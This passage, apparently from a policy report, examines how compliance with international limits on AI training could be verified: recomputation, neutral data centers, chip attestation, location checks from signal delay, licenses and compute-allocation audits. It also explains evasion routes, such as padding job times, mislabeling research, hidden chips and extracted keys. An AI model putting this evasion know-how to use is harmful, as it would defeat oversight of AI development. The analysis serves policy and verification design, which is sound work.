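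Each check can also take a lot of computing time. Re-running one minute of work from 100,000 chips would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips 100 minutes, so 300 such checks would take three weeks. Shavit expects operators to accept an extra cost of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

### Work that isn't in the records

Even if every record is true, the operator may have done other work that it didn't record. This is the main gap in recomputation, and to close it the verifier needs evidence that the records are complete.

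Compute accounting checks whether the declared jobs leave enough chip time for a violation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a data center with verified records of nearly all its significant work can credibly deny having done other significant work. Ten thousand H100s supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 of them. An operator could hide that much time by claiming that every job took about 11% longer than it did. The verifier can look for this by timing the jobs it repeats on the same type of chip, but an operator whose software is faster than declared could still hide some time.

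Work unrelated to AI, such as a climate simulation, is harder to account for because checks designed for AI models don't apply to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests moving such work to ordinary processors, using a neural network for the task so that the usual checks apply, or designing separate checks for it. If the work isn't sensitive, the operator could show it to the verifier. Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring until better methods exist, but then nobody could rule out forbidden training on the exempt chips.

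Traffic records also help, because the operator must be able to show which declared job produced each message that left the building. They protect less against secret messages coming in, because the proposed device doesn't stop an operator from hiding instructions or data in customers' prompts.

A memory-erasure proof would interrupt a secret training run. The verifier sends a chip enough random data to fill its memory, then sends a query that the chip can answer correctly and quickly only if it still holds all of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so a chip that passes has no room for a hidden model. Filling the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 takes about 26 seconds over a connection of 25 gigabits a second. The operator then reloads its declared work from files that the verifier can check.

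Suppose the verifier erased everything at a site with 10,000 H100s once a day. At 40% of full speed, the chips could put only about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP into a hidden model before it was erased, about a third of the draft treaty's limit. A site with 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in about seven hours, so it would need more frequent erasures. The proof of erasure also has to cover every disk and server that could hold a copy, which is much harder than erasing the chips, and all permitted work has to stop in the meantime.

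### A data center that both sides can trust

Recomputation requires the operator's code, data and weights, which are what it least wants a rival to see. Cryptographic proofs could in theory replace the trusted machine, but those with the strongest guarantees are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about two months.

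Shavit suggested repeating the work on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connections. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, expands this into a neutral, mutually verified data center. The two sides would build, inspect and guard it together, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either. Nothing could enter or leave without both sides' consent.

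During a check, the operator would send its encrypted records to the neutral center, where computers would confirm that the records match the earlier fingerprints. The verifier would supply the tests and could keep parts of them secret, so that the operator couldn't train a model just to pass them. Both sides would review the checking program to make sure it couldn't copy anything. The computers would then run the tests, report whether the work had followed the rules, and delete the sensitive data. The verifier would never see the weights or code.

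The center could also check a model before anyone uses it. The operator's data center would lock a newly trained model with two keys, one from the operator and one from the verifier. If the model passed its checks, the verifier would hand over its key. Until then, the operator couldn't use the model it had paid to train, so it would have a strong reason to resolve any doubts quickly.

Some questions may need human judgment. Harack and colleagues suggest letting an assessor examine agreed material inside the center and report only a yes or no, perhaps with a flag that both sides can see from outside. An assessor's memory can't be wiped as a computer's can, so assessors might have to accept a ban of several years on working for governments or major AI companies. This kind of access has some precedent, as Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled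 rooms.

The center would be an obvious target for spies, and the host country could seize it. Each side might therefore want the right to wipe or destroy its computers in an emergency. Cutting the building off from all networks would make it harder to hack, but also harder for the two governments to monitor remotely.

AI systems that use the internet are another problem. The center can't repeat what an outside website did, and a model could use the connection to move data in or out. Harack and colleagues warn that this problem may be impossible to resolve fully. The limitation is serious because so much AI work now consists of agents using outside tools.

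Harack and colleagues think governments cannot yet verify rules for AI work in data centers but could after five years of serious work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) similarly estimates that a scalable verification system may take "a few years of intense effort". Less sensitive work can already be checked on a limited scale using security features in chips such as the H100.

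Harack and colleagues expect the system to need major investment. A neutral center with 1,000 H100s would use about one megawatt, so its hardware would cost roughly $44 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt. Guards, joint inspections and much stronger security than usual would add to that. A center that had to check many large training runs would need far more chips.

Technical problems may be a bigger obstacle than money. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Construction could plausibly start at once, but the center would have to withstand the best government hackers, and Harack and colleagues know of no public solution to some of the security problems involved. They say no civilian AI data center is believed to be safe from a serious attack by a capable state. The network equipment and the automated tests for whether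 code and models follow the rules also need more development.

Governments could begin with a small center that checks work neither side considers secret, and invite experts from both countries to try to break into it. If the experts succeeded, the governments would learn what to fix before anyone entrusted the center with a frontier model.

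## Security features built into chips

Security features built into a chip could report its identity, location and workload, or stop it from working when its owner breaks a rule. Metering a data center or re-running its work takes equipment and staff at every site, and neither can be done at a site that nobody has found. The built-in features would stay with the chip wherever it went, including to a secret data center. Some of them already exist in the H100, and others have only been proposed.

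### Attestation and usage counters

Attestation is a signed report from a chip about its identity, settings or software. Each H100 leaves the factory with secret keys fused into it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, has a valid signature. A verifier can then send the chip a random number, and the chip returns a report that contains this number and is signed with its key. An operator can't reuse an old report, because the number in it would be wrong.

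A valid report is good evidence that it came from a genuine chip with approved firmware, but weaker evidence that nobody has altered the chip. Nvidia designed the H100's protections for cloud computing, where customers who don't trust each other share machines, but under a treaty the party being monitored owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's comparable protection for ordinary processors. The H100's protections also covered only jobs on a single chip when Petrie and colleagues examined them, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would cover groups of chips.

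The H100 already has counters that track how many operations it performs and how much data it exchanges with other chips. Adapting them for a treaty would be cheap. But engineers built them for debugging, and an operator who controlled the firmware could probably falsify their readings.

Even an accurate counter measures the computation of only one chip. An H100 running at 40% of full speed performs about 10²¹ FLOP in a month. A thousand of them would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time if they all trained the same model, but not if they ran a thousand separate jobs. The verifier would therefore also need to know which chips had worked together.

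### Location from signal delay

A chip could report its position from GPS, but an operator can fake GPS signals. Measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message is more secure, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to reach the chip and the signed reply has to come back, so:

maximum distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

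A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays. The verifier can narrow down the location by repeating the test and using the fastest reply, and by testing from several servers, since the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

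IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that this method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. It would need several dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's secret key as the main weakness. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer from an approved location.

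CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That error corresponds to only about 0.2 milliseconds of delay, but a circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometers, over four times the area of Singapore. The method could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not gone to Beijing, but not that the chip was in a declared data center instead of a warehouse across town.

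Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed one of the CSET researchers who compared the available ways to locate chips. The researchers concluded that only physical inspections and delay-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In their simulations of more than 10 million smuggling scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks did.

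That is a strong result for export controls, but a treaty has to deal with governments as well as smugglers. A government with a secret data center could keep its chips disconnected from the internet. The check would help only if a chip that did not respond stopped working, or if inspectors went looking for it.

### Licenses and limits on linking chips

A license is a signed message that allows a chip to run for a set time or a set number of operations. If nobody renews it, the chip slows down or stops, so a smuggled chip would soon become useless even if the verifier never found it. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some kind of off-switch.

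*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the most detailed design, which is by the researcher James Petrie. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some circuitry that the chip needs. Each block has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and a new license refills it. When the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off its part of the circuitry and the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. But blocks that small may not have room for protection against physical attacks. The blocks' keys are also built into the silicon, so if anyone broke the cryptography, owners might have to replace the chips.

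The research organization RAND describes a milder scheme, in which a chip with an expired license runs at 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the basic idea is commercially practical. But 100,000 H100s with expired licenses would still do as much work as 1,000 normal ones, enough to pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

Chips could also have built-in limits on how fast they exchange data with chips outside an approved group, though none do yet. One proposal would set this limit at one gigabyte a second. Like slow cables between groups of chips, the limit would slow forbidden training without preventing it, but an operator couldn't get around it by rewiring the building.

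### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues (2025) propose a more general design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. It gives each AI chip a second, secure processor and puts a tamper-resistant enclosure around both. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip pass through the secure processor, which applies rules the parties have agreed on. It might count operations, record fingerprints of the training data, or control which other chips the AI chip can work with. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

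This design could do much of what inspectors would otherwise have to do by hand. For example, the secure processor could save the snapshots of a chip's memory that Shavit's scheme needs. Its records could also support compute accounting by showing that a chip had not done certain work.

One enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of tiny blocks, but anyone who breaks through it can disable all the rules at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the secure processor would slow the chip down. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they think early versions may have to compromise on security and reaching a high standard could take several years.

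The enclosure may not need to be unbreakable. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing this to thousands of chips, one at a time, would be very expensive. It may be enough that an attack leaves evidence for inspectors to find, as with the seals on nuclear material.

### What is ready and what needs years

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026, including several that work outside the chip. Some mechanisms appear in more than one row of the table, because a simple version can be ready long before one that would withstand a hostile government.

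| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' billing records, recognizing training on cooperative operators' chips, rough power monitoring, trade data, physical inspection, refusing cloud service, export controls, required reports of large training runs |
| Near-term engineering | Location checks in software, chip registries, attestation with existing commercial features, identity checks on cloud customers, outside limits on networking, controls on chipmaking equipment |
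| Needs research and development | Secure counters on the chip, attestation that withstands a government, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, licenses that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, networking limits built into chips, political acceptance of remote shutdown |

Most of the chip security features that are ready now help a government regulate companies on its own territory, but the features that would help most with a treaty between rivals still need research.

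According to a 2024 estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, then another four years to get them into enough chips. If work began at the end of 2026, the features would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Plan A allows only one to two years to develop its verification technology, so it would have to start with software checks, inspectors and equipment outside the chips. Waiting is also risky, because governments can require these features only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips.

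### American rules and Nvidia's software

The United States has so far tried to locate chips mainly to stop smuggling. In 2025, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracking device in the packaging stops being useful once someone unpacks the chips.

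Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to track chips. The original bill said chips must have a "chip security mechanism" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

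That version defines the mechanism very broadly. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits at the buyer's site could satisfy the definition, and that the bill doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Predictable audits would have the same weakness as routine arms inspections.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December 2026 that the act was in the House's final version of the annual defense bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that attaching the act to the bill has inhibited debate.

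The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

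Nvidia's software makes Foster's account plausible. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and assesses their location from server data and signal delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and the chips covered so far are a tiny share of the world's total.

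Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. The first objection looks weaker now that Nvidia has working tracking software, but the second still holds. Knowing that a chip is in Singapore doesn't show whether it is serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one.

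The Commerce Department addressed this gap with a separate rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Overseas data centers now need a license to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). An H100 scores about 16,000 points under the usual American formula, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. Data centers already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. The rule depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, which they can't learn by checking a chip's location.

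### Why a rival might refuse the chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

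Even if the allegation was unfounded, the fear behind it is reasonable. Whoever issues the licenses for a country's chips can shut down its data centers by letting the licenses expire. Features that only report information are less threatening, but they can still reveal where a country keeps its computing power. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says that Fleet Intelligence can track processors for US government audits. Chinese buyers are unlikely to find that reassuring.

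China can also decline to buy the chips. In November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. Security may not be the main reason, because China also wants to build up its own chip industry. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that American sales of H200s do not appear to have changed that plan.

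A treaty would therefore have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. The United States would then have to rely on reports from chips designed by a Chinese company, just as China would have to rely on reports from Nvidia's.

Open designs would help experts from any country look for hidden functions, and Petrie and colleagues recommend building the secure processor from published designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so the two sides could also choose finished chips at random, cut them open and compare them with the design. As with job records, a random sample of 300 would probably expose tampering that affected 1% of the chips. At about $31,000 for each H100, destroying 300 would cost over $9 million, which a government could afford.

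The sample would be less useful against a backdoor added during design or manufacturing. Every chip might contain it, so inspectors could easily obtain an affected chip, but they would have to recognize the backdoor among billions of transistors. This is a good reason to put the treaty's functions in a small, separate processor, which is much easier to examine than an entire AI chip. Inspectors could also check what the chips report against readings from power meters and network taps. If a chip reported that it was idle while drawing full power, they would know that something was wrong.

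The parties could also share control of the licenses. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from every government in an agreed group, or from a majority of them. If approval had to be unanimous, any one government could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A majority rule would avoid that, but a country in the minority could lose its computing power in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI. No detailed design for sharing control exists, and agreeing on one may be harder than agreeing on the technical features. A treaty could start with chips that only report, and leave shutdowns to inspectors.

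### The chips already sold

New security features won't help much at first, because AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s already exist without most of them. Software updates could add location checks based on signal delay to chips such as the H100, which can already sign reports. Older chips may lack the necessary security, and an owner who wants to conceal violations has no reason to install an update.

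Another option is to add a secure device to existing hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Installers would still have to visit every declared data center and work on its servers, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody later removed or bypassed the device. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that external equipment might be enough for chips without built-in security, but they leave open whether it would work in every case.

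Old chips would become a smaller share of the total as companies installed new ones. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had security features, today's chips would make up 40% of computing power after one year and less than 3% after four. But this would take much longer if a treaty slowed chip production, and the old chips would still provide the same 20 million H100-equivalents of computing power.

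Engineers also can't retrofit chips they haven't found. An operator that hid 10,000 H100s before a treaty began could keep using them without a license until they wore out.

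## Tracking the pace of research through compute accounts

A verifier that had found every chip and could read each chip's usage counter would know how much computing an operator could do, but not how fast the operator's AI was improving. Suppose two operators each have a million H100-equivalents, and one uses 20% of them for research while the other uses 66%. The second does over three times as much research, but satellites and chip registers would show no difference between them.

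An operator whose stock of chips stayed constant for a year might still have made a great deal of progress, because better algorithms let developers train better models with the compute they already have (Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

The count becomes even less informative when AI does much of the research. Hiring human researchers takes months, and outsiders may notice. But an operator whose AI agents write code and run experiments can expand its research capacity overnight by moving chips from customer service to running more agents, without adding chips, buildings or employees.

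### Indicators of progress

| Indicator | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on research | How much hardware goes into making better models | Ideas that need little compute, and research under another label |
| Number of experiments | How active the research program is | The size and value of each experiment |
| Internal use of AI agents | How much of the work AI does | Whether that work leads to better models |
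| Staff surveys | How much faster employees think AI makes them | Employees' mistakes, and pressure to give a certain answer |
| Training compute of each model | The size of the largest runs | Earlier experiments and better algorithms |
| Test scores of unreleased models | What the newest models can do | Discoveries not yet used in a model, and abilities outside the tests |

Test scores come closest to measuring progress itself. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US government measure frontier models' abilities with a single combined score, preferably including private tests that companies can't prepare for. But a model can't be scored until it exists, and a verifier worried about a sudden acceleration would want some warning before then.

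The training compute of each model would be the quickest figure to obtain. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know it and could publish it right away. It would be useful, but final training runs use only a small part of a company's research compute.

The most detailed plans for pacing AI rely on total research compute because it includes the compute used for experiments and AI agents as well as final training runs, and because an operator has to use the compute before getting results.

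### How the accounts would work

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and have an independent auditor check the reports. It calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the procedure.

A company would begin by logging every workload on its chips. Each entry would give the chip type, the hours used, the time and who started the job. For research jobs, the log would also record the code and datasets. For inference, it would record which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the company later used that text for training. If an AI agent launched an experiment, the log would link the experiment to the agent, so an auditor could trace a chain of automated research back to its start.

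The log would contain no transcripts of conversations with customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data. An auditor could see how much computing these customers used but not what they had asked the model to do.

The company would then convert its chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose it uses 60,000 H100s for research and 150,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to serve customers. Research uses 29% of the chips. But one H100 is equivalent to about 1.5 Trainium2 chips, so the chips serving customers are equivalent to only 100,000 H100s, and research uses 37.5% of the compute. If the company could choose how to count, it could meet a 30% cap on research by counting chips, without changing how it uses them. Dean and Larsen would require the company to publish its conversion ratios.

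Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Capability work would include experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that helps with these. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or not yet in use. An auditor could check that estimate against power meter readings, since idle chips draw much less electricity.

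Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals about every two weeks. Each report would explain the method, list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capability work, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project, though readers would still have to recognize it from the description.

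Companies should also face penalties for lying in these reports. Dean and Larsen would start by including the reports in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, then move them into financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect that a chief executive who could be punished for a false report would have the company check its figures more carefully.

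In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor must confirm both that the company used the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and that it isn't using other compute the auditor can't see. Re-running a sample of jobs helps check the claims about visible compute. Finding any hidden compute requires an inventory of all the compute the company owns or rents.

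### Deciding what counts as capability research

Even an auditor with perfect logs would have to decide which jobs make AI more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. First, cutting the compute used for capability work, as defined, should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should remain true when companies redescribe their work to escape the limit. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job.

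Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would pass all three tests. Westover and Sheffield reject this because companies would then have no compute left for safety research. They also want the public to keep using AI, since this spreads its power and knowledge of what it can do. They therefore exempt some activities, but would rather count too much as capability work than too little. If the boundary proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety research and narrow product development.

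They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. This is more doubtful, since about half of the 36 innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* needed only a handful of chips. But the list covers only ideas that successful models adopted, and finding them may also have required many failed experiments. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute needed doubled each year. A compute cap would probably slow this kind of research much more than research that needs few chips.

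In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested a way to avoid the classification problem. A company would have to devote at least 70% of its compute to customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors wouldn't judge whether the safety research was really about safety, but the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from it, so any capability discovery would go to its competitors too. This is a clever incentive, but publishing capability discoveries might speed up the whole field.

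### Moving compute away from research

Once the accounts exist, a company can promise to change the allocation, and others can check whether it has. Dean and Larsen give an example of a company before and after such a change.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the text later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving other customers | 19% | 51% |
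| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows add up to the capability share, which falls from 66% to 20%. A million H100-equivalents supply 336 million chip-hours in two weeks, so capability work would fall from about 222 million chip-hours to 67 million. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 would go to serving customers, seven to misuse checks and seven to non-capability research.

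Because the cap is a percentage, the amount of research would still grow as the company's total compute grew. If that total increased 2.5-fold a year, 20% of it after about 16 months would be as much compute as 66% was at the start. Research would still have only 30% of the compute it would have had without the cap.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in a blog post also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They call the estimate rough and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. An estimate like this depends on how long the acceleration would take at full speed, and how much more slowly it would go with less compute:

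delay = time at full speed × (slowdown factor − 1)

Reducing the capability share from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. If progress slowed by the same factor, research that would have taken three and a half months would take over fifteen, a delay of about a year. If progress slowed only by a factor of two, the same delay would result from research that would have taken a year. The slowdown would probably be smaller than the cut in compute, because a company would drop its least promising experiments first.

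Researchers disagree about how strongly AI progress depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that compute for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. If AI agents could find large improvements by reasoning alone or with tiny experiments, moving compute elsewhere would slow progress much less.

Larsen and Dean expect that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use it to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's proposed halt.

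It also isn't obvious that customers should receive most of the compute taken from research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe without depriving customers of too much service. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the risk from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research improved on these results by at most one percentage point.

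These numbers depend on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody knows. But Gan's model illustrates that slowing research and improving safety are different goals. Moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive.

### Where the accounts can fail

Dean and Larsen argue that their own basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. A company that only publishes its allocation gains little by misstating the figures, but under a 15% cap, each percentage point of hidden research would give it an advantage over competitors.

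They think additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even under this pressure. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than it should. This would weaken a slowdown but not ruin it. However, accounts with that much error couldn't be used to enforce the draft treaty's limit on training, because 6% of the compute at a company with a million H100-equivalents could complete about 29 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP every two weeks.

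Dean and Larsen worry most about compute left out of the accounts and capability work reported under a different label. A company might benefit from research done by a partner, supplier or startup whose chips it doesn't report. Both problems can arise without an outright lie, as employees learn which descriptions keep a project out of the capped category. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company isn't doing either of these things. A group of employees could still hide work from their executives, who would then sign a false report in good faith.

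A bill in California shows how easily such gaps get into law. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in December 2026. From April 2027, it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research, at a percentage the bill doesn't yet specify. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they find several faults with it:

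- The cap covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so companies could do their research with smaller ones.
- Each developer could choose how to measure its computing and which chips to assign to research, and so reduce the share it reports.
- Startups could do research with a frontier developer's models, and the results might find their way back to the developer.
- Independent verification would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit.

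The delay in verification seems especially hard to justify because Lifland and colleagues themselves expect AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027. The earliest of their median forecasts is May of that year. If they are right, the auditors would arrive more than a year too late.

### Caps, waiting periods and safety gates

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks compute limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but says they also seem fairly easy to game. Leicht would use them in sequence with safety gates, which a company must pass before developing further, and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht argues that governments should prepare all of these now, because frightened politicians will otherwise do something cruder, such as shutting down a lab or ordering companies to use all their compute for customers.

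IFP proposes that experts first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and that companies face incentives to move resources elsewhere only after passing a set threshold. This would be less of a burden if the danger never appears. But someone would have to monitor the research before companies reach the threshold, so the accounts would have to start before the restrictions.

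The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger would rather stop companies from using their newest models internally than move their compute. A company could then train a powerful model but couldn't immediately use it to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a weak version of this rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promises that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds this absurdly short because, even with six more generations of models between the start of an intelligence explosion and its most dangerous stage, the waits would add only 12 weeks. Lifland and colleagues had suggested a lag of perhaps nine months.

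In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a reply to Hubinger, Lifland and Dean (writing as elifland and romeo, 2026) rate compute caps as about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when AI does most of the research. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two.

A waiting period doesn't remove the need for accounts either. Lifland points out that an auditor would have to make sure no internal job was running a restricted model, and nobody was using the company's public service to do research and bringing the results back inside. A company could also use chips that the auditor didn't know about to break the rule.

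Lifland makes a similar argument against delaying only large training runs. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay, building up what Lifland calls a "software overhang". If algorithms became ten times as efficient in a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess at the current rate, the first run after a year's pause could produce a sudden jump in ability. Spies could also steal the unused discoveries during the pause. Slowing the research itself avoids these problems, but requires much closer monitoring of how the company uses its chips.

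### If the auditor answers to another government

Most of these plans are for American companies and auditors. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. A rival government would then have to find the accounts convincing.

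A company's contracted auditor can read its code, datasets and transcripts, but the company would refuse to show them to a foreign state's auditor. If the foreign auditor saw only totals, such as the share of compute used for training, it would be relying on logging software that the operator wrote and ran. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such totals are weak evidence of compliance between hostile states. A verifier would need tamper-resistant evidence about individual jobs and protection against hidden ones.

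Re-running a sample of jobs in a neutral data center could show that the log entries were true, but human assessors would have to decide which jobs were capability research, because that depends on what the researchers were trying to learn. An American and a Chinese assessor might disagree about how to label many of the jobs, and neither country's courts could settle their disputes for both countries.

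Legal penalties would also be a much weaker deterrent. An executive may tell the truth to an American auditor for fear of prosecution, but a government that had decided to cheat could order a false report and protect whoever signed it. The accounts would also have to cover the whole country, since a state could move research from a declared company to another firm or a military laboratory.

An international body might get more access than a rival, especially if it hired assessors from countries without frontier projects and published only whether each operator had complied. It could also apply the same definitions and chip conversions to every operator. The United Nations brief lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers could check today or in the near future. This is reasonable for the amount, but optimistic for the allocation if the operator's government is helping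 it cheat.

Governments would also have to agree on whether to cap capability research as a share of each company's compute or at a fixed amount. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. At those levels of spending, a 15% cap would still let Anthropic spend more on capability research than the two Chinese companies together spent on all their computing. China might reasonably prefer a fixed limit in chip-hours, which would mainly constrain American companies.

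## Checking safety practices and model tests

A company can limit capability research to 15% of its compute and still build a model that helps people design viruses. It can also let AI agents work unmonitored on its own systems. Neither problem shows up in records of compute use, so a verifier also has to examine the models and how staff handle them.

### What a verifier would examine

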